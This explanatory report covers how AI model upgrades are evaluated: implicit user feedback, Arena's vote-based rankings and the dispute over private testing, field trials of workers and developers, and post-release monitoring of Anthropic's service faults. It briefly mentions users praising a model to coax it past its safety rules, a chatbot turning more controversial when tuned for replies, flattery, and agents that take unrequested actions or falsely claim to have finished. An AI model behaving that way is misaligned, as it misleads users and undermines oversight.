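A language model finds this feedback by reading the conversation and labelling each user message after the first. How much feedback it finds depends on its instructions. Under one prompt from *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model must look for words such as "no" and "undo", treat moving on to the next step as positive, and lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral. A detector for agents in *TRACE* (2026) also looks for tool errors, repetition and abandoned sessions.

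Such feedback is much more common than hearts. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Most feedback in their data was negative. The sample included only conversations with a second message, so it leaves out everyone who left after one answer, satisfied or not.

Language models have had difficulty finding the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues labelled, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Beyond Fluent Responses* by using labels from the users themselves. Users marked the answers that dissatisfied them in 107 conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers tested whether software could pick out the messages that came straight after those answers. These made up 17.8% of the messages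 in the data.

The scores are average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and about 20% when also given the answer before it. In one case, it appeared to misclassify a change of subject as a complaint. The best method, a small model trained for the task, scored 33%. The data set is small, but the result suggests that many people don't show their dissatisfaction in what they type next.

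Studies that report better accuracy often compare the model's judgements with those of outside readers. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), manual reviews matched a model's satisfaction scores in more than 87% of cases. The reviewers saw the same transcripts as the model, so both could miss a user who was disappointed but polite. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models predicted whether users would be satisfied with parts of a personalised research tool. Even with the same papers and context as the users, they did no better than always guessing the more common reaction.

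A correction also doesn't always mean that the answer was bad. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classified only 48% of the negative feedback in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A rise in corrections after a launch could therefore mean that people have become pickier or started making more personal requests.

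The content of a complaint can still be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash revise answers that users had complained about, and it fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A second, stronger model then judged the two revisions against each other. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in just 34% of cases. This figure is uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human labels on real conversations. But when the researchers damaged good answers themselves, so that they knew the correct repair, and only the revision based on the complaint made that repair, the judge chose it in only 55% of cases. An offline test with a model as grader may therefore miss improvements that users asked for.

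Users' follow-up messages can also supply a test's scoring rules. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 requests from WildChat and extracted what each user turned out to want from the messages that followed. They found an average of 2.9 expectations per request. Six models then answered requests from the half of the collection set aside for testing, and a grader scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer met the expectations. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 2.72. When models tried to guess the expectations from the first message, even ten guesses covered only about 40% of them.

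These scores make models look worse than they are in everyday use. The collection leaves out people who were satisfied with the first answer, and it counts only what the first answer lacked. Some users may have thought of a requirement only after reading that answer. The six models were also old or small. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores, but that check didn't test whether the extracted expectations were what users really wanted. The test is better for comparing an old model with a new one, if neither wrote the original answers.

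Praise can be misleading too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users were praising it to encourage it to continue. Aiming for longer conversations is no safer. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers had a chatbot favour answers that were likely to get a reply, and its messages became more controversial. When they favoured signs of joy together with longer replies, the share of controversial messages fell from 17% to 8.5%.

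### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known site for comparing models by votes. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score s and assumes that

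P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)]

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A is about 140 points ahead of C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

That prediction assumes that a model's strength is a single quantity. If model A is best at code and model C at poems, the result depends on what voters ask for, just as the gain in everyday use depends on the mix of requests.

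Small gaps in ratings mean little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, while Gemini 4 Argon had 1520. A 7-point gap means that voters would choose Carbon over Argon about 51% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 19,000 direct votes between the two, excluding ties.

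Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered Arena's ranking in seventh place with 1503 points, the same score as the company's much older Claude Opus 4.6. On average, then, voters had no clear preference between the two for the requests they brought to the site. Fable may still be much better at long or difficult work, but someone who mostly asks the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask may notice little difference.

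Voters also tend to favour long, well-formatted answers. Future AGI, which sells testing tools, notes that Arena offers a style-controlled ranking for this reason. The correction adds differences in length and formatting to the formula and estimates their effect from the votes. For example, if A wins 60% of votes against B, it leads by 70 points. If A's answers are longer, and that much extra length adds 50 points to a model's lead across all votes, A's corrected lead is 20 points, or 53% of votes. The correction may remove credit for details that users wanted, and it doesn't address flattery or false confidence.

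### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million Arena votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and accused the site of favouring large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company could then publish only the score of its best version.

Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena's team replied that the two results were within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer can take advantage of this random variation to get a higher score by submitting many versions.

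The advantage shrinks as each version gets more votes. The intervals in the test with identical models imply that each score had a standard error of about 10 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average, which is almost the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high, which matches Arena's estimate for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives a gain of 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena also objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily.

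The bias fades as a published model collects new votes. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the published model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Private testing also lets a company choose the version that voters really do like best, and new votes don't remove that effect. Arena's team defended this, The Decoder reported, by saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is reasonable for style and tone. But the GPT-4o update also looked good to the users who tried it, so a high score is weak evidence that the answers serve people well.

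Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result can't be applied directly to the live ranking. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style requests without a similar gain elsewhere.

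Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Arena as a business

That service brought Arena's annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October the company raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena says more than 10 million people use it each month, and reports totals of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, although some conversations have nothing to vote on.

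Votes between two answers don't suit agents well, because a task may take an hour and produce a folder of files. Arena therefore has a separate ranking for agents, in which each session gets a randomly chosen model. When the ranking began, it combined five signals: the user's final approval or disapproval, the balance of praise and complaints, whether the user accepted the agent's corrections, how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. A model's score is its average result minus the average for all models.

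This is in effect a permanent live experiment that the public can follow. In one week it covered 160,480 tasks, 17.5% of them coding. Random assignment makes it fairer than comparing users of different products, but the ratings are still voluntary, and someone who downloads a finished file and leaves may neither praise nor complain. Arena revised its signals in November 2026. It has also added an alignment ranking, which covers faults such as taking unrequested actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

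### Complaints in the first weeks

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, gave shorter answers and made simple mistakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the software that chooses a model variant for each request had failed for part of the launch, which made GPT-5 seem less capable. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

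These complaints were about at least two different things. The faulty routing made answers worse for a while and could be repaired. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth had lost something they valued, however well GPT-5 did on benchmarks, though some of them may also have missed being flattered.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common either problem was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 10,000 had posted a complaint, there would have been 70,000 posts, enough to dominate a forum.

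A similar protest followed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Fans of the old model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* on the technology site TechRadar (Blake, 2026). People who preferred the newer models had little reason to protest. The protest is therefore good evidence that some people felt worse off, but we can't tell from it whether the average user was worse off.

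Complaints are most useful when they include an example that someone can check, and users' reports have exposed real faults in Claude. A company can run the request on the old and new versions and show the person both answers without labels. If the person can't tell the versions apart over several requests, the complaint may be about the change itself or about a fault that the company has since repaired. If they consistently prefer the old version, the company can look for similar requests in its traffic and measure how many other people the upgrade has made worse off.

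## Field trials: whether people get better results

Field trials measure the results of people's work, because someone can give an answer a thumbs-up and still end up with a poor translation or a late project. Researchers give people real or realistic tasks, vary the AI they can use, and time or grade the work. In the formula for the gain in use, q here stands for the quality of the person's work instead of the quality of the model's answer.

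Most trials compare people who have AI with people who have none. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 40 with the old model and 38 with the new one. A trial of the new model against no AI would show a 22-minute saving, but only 2 of those minutes would come from the upgrade. To test a launch claim that a new model is better, researchers have to give some people the old model and others the new one.

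### Workers with stronger and weaker models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that come close to this. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 models chosen at random. The largest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used just over 100 times as much training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) as the smallest. Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

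Translators without AI took an average of 601 seconds per text, while those using any of the models took 414, or 31% less. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by about 51 seconds, or 12.3%, and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in the period Merali studied, so a year of progress would save roughly 40 seconds on a seven-minute job.

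The 12.3% time saving is somewhat uncertain. When Merali analysed the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to very slow translations, the saving was about 9%. The standard errors are also probably too small, because Merali appears to have calculated them as if each translator's five translations were independent.

Merali reports that slower translators gained four times as much from stronger models as faster ones did. Each tenfold increase in compute saved slower translators 21.1% (about 90 seconds) and faster ones 4.9% (about 21 seconds). Both percentages seem to be relative to the average time for all translators. Slower translators had more time to save, so the gap is probably smaller relative to each group's own usual time.

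A second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) studied office work. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts each did one task, such as revising a report or evaluating contracts, again either alone or with one of 13 models. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the participant's $15 fee.

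The headline finding is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. To calculate this, Merali ordered the workers by the release date of their model and placed those without AI at November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the 8% combines the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% fall in task time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% faster to 6% slower. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stronger models made these workers faster than weaker ones did.

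Merali also reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, but average time per task fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance. The two figures can differ this much because very fast workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. Two people who each spend 30 minutes on a $15 task earn $0.50 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, their average time is still 30 minutes, but their average earnings rise to $1.64 a minute. The 81% is also relative to a baseline that the statistical model predicts for one group of workers. Compared with the plain average for everyone without AI, the rise is 50%.

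### When better answers do not become better work

On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, AI raised the average grade for quality from 3.52 to 4.34 out of 7. Merali also had the graders mark answers the models produced alone. Those answers improved by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest models averaged more than 6. But people who used the models got about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. The 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on these people's grades is roughly −0.33 to +0.27 points, so their grades are unlikely to rise as steeply as the models' own.

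Workers with weak models improved on the model's draft, but workers with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than their own work, and that they pull much better drafts down towards their own level. The fixed fee per task may also explain the result, since it gave workers a reason to finish quickly. Another possibility is that some workers gave the model only part of the material it received when it worked alone. In that case, a product that reads the whole file for the user could recover much of the lost quality.

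The translators' grades rose with stronger models, so the plateau doesn't apply to all kinds of work. A translator can paste in the entire text and often use the reply almost unchanged, while a consultant first has to explain a client's situation.

AI did not clearly help with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But the workers had only a text chat window, so they had to carry out those steps themselves. Current agents can operate the software, so this part of the result is probably out of date.

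A trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford also found that language models identified medical conditions well on their own, but members of the public who used them did not. Someone with a bad headache may not mention a stiff neck, or may pick the wrong cause from the model's list. A new model that scores higher on medical exams would fix neither problem. A model that asks about the neck might fix the first, but a test that gives the model all the symptoms at the start can't detect that improvement.

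The product around the model matters just as much when the user is a professional. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, developed an assistant called AI Consult. Penda had started with decision trees in its electronic patient records, which gave reminders about some common conditions but could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians see in a day. An early assistant based on a language model improved some aspects of care. Penda then had to work out how to get more clinicians to use the assistant, and how it could step in at important decisions without producing so many alerts that clinicians stopped reading them.

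A trial of a clinical alert tool measures the model and the workflow together. If clinicians ignore half of the alerts, a new model that makes every alert 10% more useful improves care by at most half as much as it would if they read them all. Changing when the alerts appear could easily matter more than changing the model. A good result with one model may not carry over to its successor, even in the same clinics, because a model that raises more alerts could make clinicians pay less attention to each one.

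### Developers who thought they were faster

People can be wrong about whether AI helped them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study of 16 developers who did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

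The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Anyone relying on a survey of these developers about their speed would have wrongly concluded that AI helped.

The slowdown was measured among developers who knew their projects extremely well and used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to define for the study, although AI might have saved more time on them.

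METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
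| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results in the first two rows may not be due to better models alone, because the trial had changed in other ways. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

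A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on the first 50 and 60% on the other 50, so the average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds 25 of the tasks in the second group, the trial covers 75 tasks and the average saving falls to about 27%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before the rest are assigned.

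Some developers also failed to finish tasks assigned to them without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it was. Task times were also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

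As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, so this bias grows with the effect the trial is meant to measure. METR considered randomizing by developer instead of by task, so that each developer would use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might decline to take part, and the trial would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

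### Faster work and more useful work

Time saved on a task can also exaggerate what a person gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard in one hour instead of 20, and so is 20 times as fast at that task. But without AI the researcher might have made a simple chart in an hour, so the real gain is only how much more useful the dashboard is than the chart. The survey still depends on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

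Company records don't rely on self-reports and can track work for longer than most trials. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on software engineers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. The study wasn't randomised, so it relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

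Engineers wrote 12% more lines of code after their firms adopted coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, but that increase could be due to chance. They wrote 30% more after their firms adopted agents. Yet Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished issues, which are the units of work that firms put into use. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

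The extra code got held up in review. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. That fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass automated tests. So a model that writes code twice as fast may only lengthen the review queue, while one that needs fewer corrections could shorten it even if it writes no faster.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites similar figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than output. These figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same companies.

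### Public field testing at NIST

All these trials concern work or medical care, but only 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were about work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried field testing on tasks closer to home life. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that tests complete applications at three levels. In ARIA, model testing checks whether an application can do what its maker claims, red teaming tries to provoke harmful behaviour, and field testing looks for good and bad effects in regular use.

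*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Five organisations submitted seven applications. Reviewers labelled the testers' conversations with the applications, and the testers filled in questionnaires about their experience. An application can do well at one level of testing and badly at another. For example, a meal planner might produce a balanced menu in a model test but leave field testers unsure which ingredients they could swap.

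The ARIA pilot did not compare old and new models. Using ARIA for that would require putting two models into the same application, assigning testers to them at random and keeping everything else the same. The scoring would also have to account for measurement uncertainty and include formal statistical comparisons. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a small difference between the two models was real. NIST, which combines the different kinds of data in what it calls measurement trees, listed both additions among its plans in the pilot report.

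NIST published the pilot plan in May 2024 and the report in November 2025. In September 2026, it added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Other organisations could use the manual to run the same scenarios on newer systems far more often than NIST has.

### Trials that take longer than a model lasts

A field trial takes months because researchers have to recruit people, let them work, grade the results and write a report. But most of the AI traffic that Vercel measured ran on models less than two months old. Platformer, a technology newsletter, complains that productivity studies lag far behind AI development, citing METR's first trial as an example.

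Some findings stay relevant longer than others as models change. The 19% slowdown depended on what Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet could do, so it can't be used to estimate a current model's effect. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which may have less to do with the model and is a good reason to distrust such impressions after any launch. Slow code review is also likely to continue with newer models, at least until companies change how they review code.

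METR has since tested a design that solves part of the problem. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Each used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

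Nobody in this trial had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had for refusing or withholding tasks. The trial also tested an upgrade directly. But one task is a very small sample of what people do with AI, and a script's running time is easy to measure and improve step by step. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter may gain much less from the same upgrade.

Although this trial was short, Fable 5 had two successors by the time METR published it on 30 November 2026. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had reviewed Fable 5.1 on 1 September and judged it faster and easier to understand than Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had reviewed Fable 5.2 in mid-November, recommending it for long and difficult jobs but considering it no appreciable improvement on Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. A trial using only difficult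 research tasks could not test that judgement about everyday use.

One remedy is an ongoing trial that keeps the same tasks, recruitment and grading and adds each new model as it comes out. Researchers would do most of the preparation once and could decide in advance how to analyse every new result. METR's pilot could become such a trial. Merali's experiments show that one design can cover 13 models at once, though they had too few people per model to compare one version with the next.

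The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the gain. The standard errors in Merali's office experiment imply that the standard deviation of task times was about 80% of the average. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of workers per model is roughly

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

To detect an 8% fall in task time, a trial would need 15.7 × (0.80 / 0.08)², or about 1,600 workers for each model. Detecting a 2% fall, about three months of progress at that rate, would take 25,000 per model. If a new model cut the time by 45%, as in METR's pilot, the trial would need only about 50 workers per model under the same assumptions. A standing trial could therefore quickly confirm a large gain on a suitable task, but it would need too many workers to measure the small gains from every release.

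Earlier data on the same people can reduce the number of workers needed, as in a live experiment. If each person first does a similar task, and times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, about 800 workers per model would be enough to detect the 8% fall.

A standing trial also has to keep testing the old model alongside the new one, because people tested six months later will have had more practice with AI. If the developer withdraws the old model, the trial can still link later models to it through a chain of comparisons. If the second model cuts task time by 10% compared with the first, and the third by 10% compared with the second, tasks take 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% as long with the third model as with the first. But if each comparison has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, which grows with every further release.

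Fixed tasks also become less useful over time. Someone who has already made a script run faster will do it more quickly the second time, so each new model needs new participants or new tasks of equal difficulty. Once solutions are public, they may end up in training data, as they did with SWE-bench. When people start using better models for harder work, a fixed set of tasks will not include that work. Researchers could add some new tasks each year and have people do them with both the latest model and the previous one, while keeping enough old tasks to compare results across years.

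## Monitoring after release: faults found late, public reports and outside audits

A gain that users get at launch can shrink later, because the developer keeps changing the servers, hidden instructions and default settings around the model. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which has twice confirmed, after weeks of complaints, that Claude had become worse for some users. Both times, the faults were in the system around the model, not in the trained network.

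### Three server faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three overlapping faults.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made this misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Routing was "sticky", so someone who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while other people noticed nothing. Even at 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independently routed messages has a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted.

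On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to characters that rarely belong in an answer. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was harder to find. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text and then choosing among the likeliest. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the likeliest pieces, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related error hid this fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same request could then work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.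 The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. These checks didn't reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The scores were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

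Anthropic began investigating in late August because complaints kept growing. Users' examples helped engineers isolate the faults, and reports about Opus 3 led them to undo the text-selection change for that model on 12 September. Engineers fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and the fix took another 12 days to reach all of the company's own products.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. It added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most likely text, which is slightly less efficient.

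### Three product changes in 2026

The next case involved Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes the problems to three separate changes. These did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. The company announced the change in the product and made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

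On 26 March a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in Claude Code. The software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when someone returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and the bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner.

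The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, as well as several kinds of automated test. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the system prompt at a time, and found that the instruction lowered programming performance by 3% on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after the release.

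Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since early March. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to the analysis, Claude had gone from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately, and its reasoning had become shorter.

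Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News under the name bcherny that an earlier change had hidden the reasoning from view without reducing it. That is a good objection to measuring the length of the visible reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the model read fewer files. The shift that Laurenzo found began in late February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's account may not explain all of it. Even so, the software developer Simon Willison was right to conclude after Anthropic's admission that the complaints had a real basis (Willison, 2026).

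Anthropic says that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible. It has promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality.

InfoQ quotes a user who wants to be told when the system prompt changes after Anthropic has published benchmark scores. That seems reasonable, since a buyer can't otherwise know that the current system differs from the one tested. Another user points out that someone working with Claude notices a drop in quality and can correct it, while an automated process may pass the bad output through several more steps.

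### How a small fault disappears in the average

Anthropic has not published failure rates for the misrouted requests, but a made-up example shows why the fault was so hard to detect in the first weeks. Suppose 5% of answers normally fail and 50% of misrouted ones do. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%.

By the usual sample-size formula, a company would need about 59,000 graded requests from before the fault and 59,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. If the grader is a machine that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the company would need about 96,000 from each period.

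A large provider has more than enough traffic for this, but a bigger sample doesn't correct for changes in the mix of requests. Suppose programming requests fail 14% of the time and all others 4%. If programming grows from 10% to 13.6% of use, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.36%, even though no new fault has occurred.

Comparing groups of servers over the same period largely avoids this, provided they receive similar requests, and needs far fewer grades.

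| What the company compares | Failure rates | Graded requests in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before and after 0.8% are misrouted | 5% and 5.36% | 59,000 |
| All requests before and after 16% are misrouted | 5% and 12.2% | 230 |
| Normal servers and wrong ones, if a fifth of the latter's requests are misrouted | 5% and 14% | 160 |
| Normal servers and wrong ones, if all of the latter's requests are misrouted | 5% and 50% | 12 |

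The formula is only approximate for a sample of 12, and an exact calculation would require a few more requests. The company also doesn't know in advance which servers are faulty. If it has 100 groups of servers and uses a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, in the last of these cases it needs about 27 graded requests from each group, or 2,700 in total. Without splitting the requests by group, it would need 59,000 from the current period alone, more than 20 times as many.

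Comparing software versions works the same way. If a new version of a coding tool reaches some users before others, the company can compare the two groups while both versions are in use. To detect a fault that affects only some sessions, the company also needs to examine those sessions separately. Anthropic's reasoning bug, for example, affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Suppose such sessions are 10% of the total, and the bug doubles their failure rate from 10% to 20% while the rest stay at 10%. Detecting the rise in the overall failure rate from 10% to 11% takes about 14,750 graded sessions before the change and as many after it. Using only idle sessions, about 200 from each period are enough, but the company must have recorded how long each session was idle.

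### The parts of a monitoring system

As one part of monitoring, the company sends the same test questions through the live product every day, so that changes in what users ask can't affect the score. The test requests have to use the same servers and hidden instructions as customers' requests. If the product keeps each session on one server, which is called sticky routing, each question also needs its own session. Otherwise the whole test might run on one healthy server and miss faults on the others.

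Suppose a company sends a model 300 test questions a day and normally sees 15 failures. With the failure rates above, misrouting 0.8% of the questions would add about one failure, which nobody would notice. Misrouting 16% would add about 22, which would be obvious the same day. Daily testing therefore catches large faults quickly but misses small ones. It also misses faults that occur only in circumstances the test leaves out, so some tests should include an hour's pause, a very long input or a resumed conversation.

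A developer can test for server faults more sensitively by giving two servers the same text and comparing the probabilities they calculate for what comes next. The probabilities should be almost identical, so a large difference would suggest that a server is faulty, without anyone having to judge an answer.

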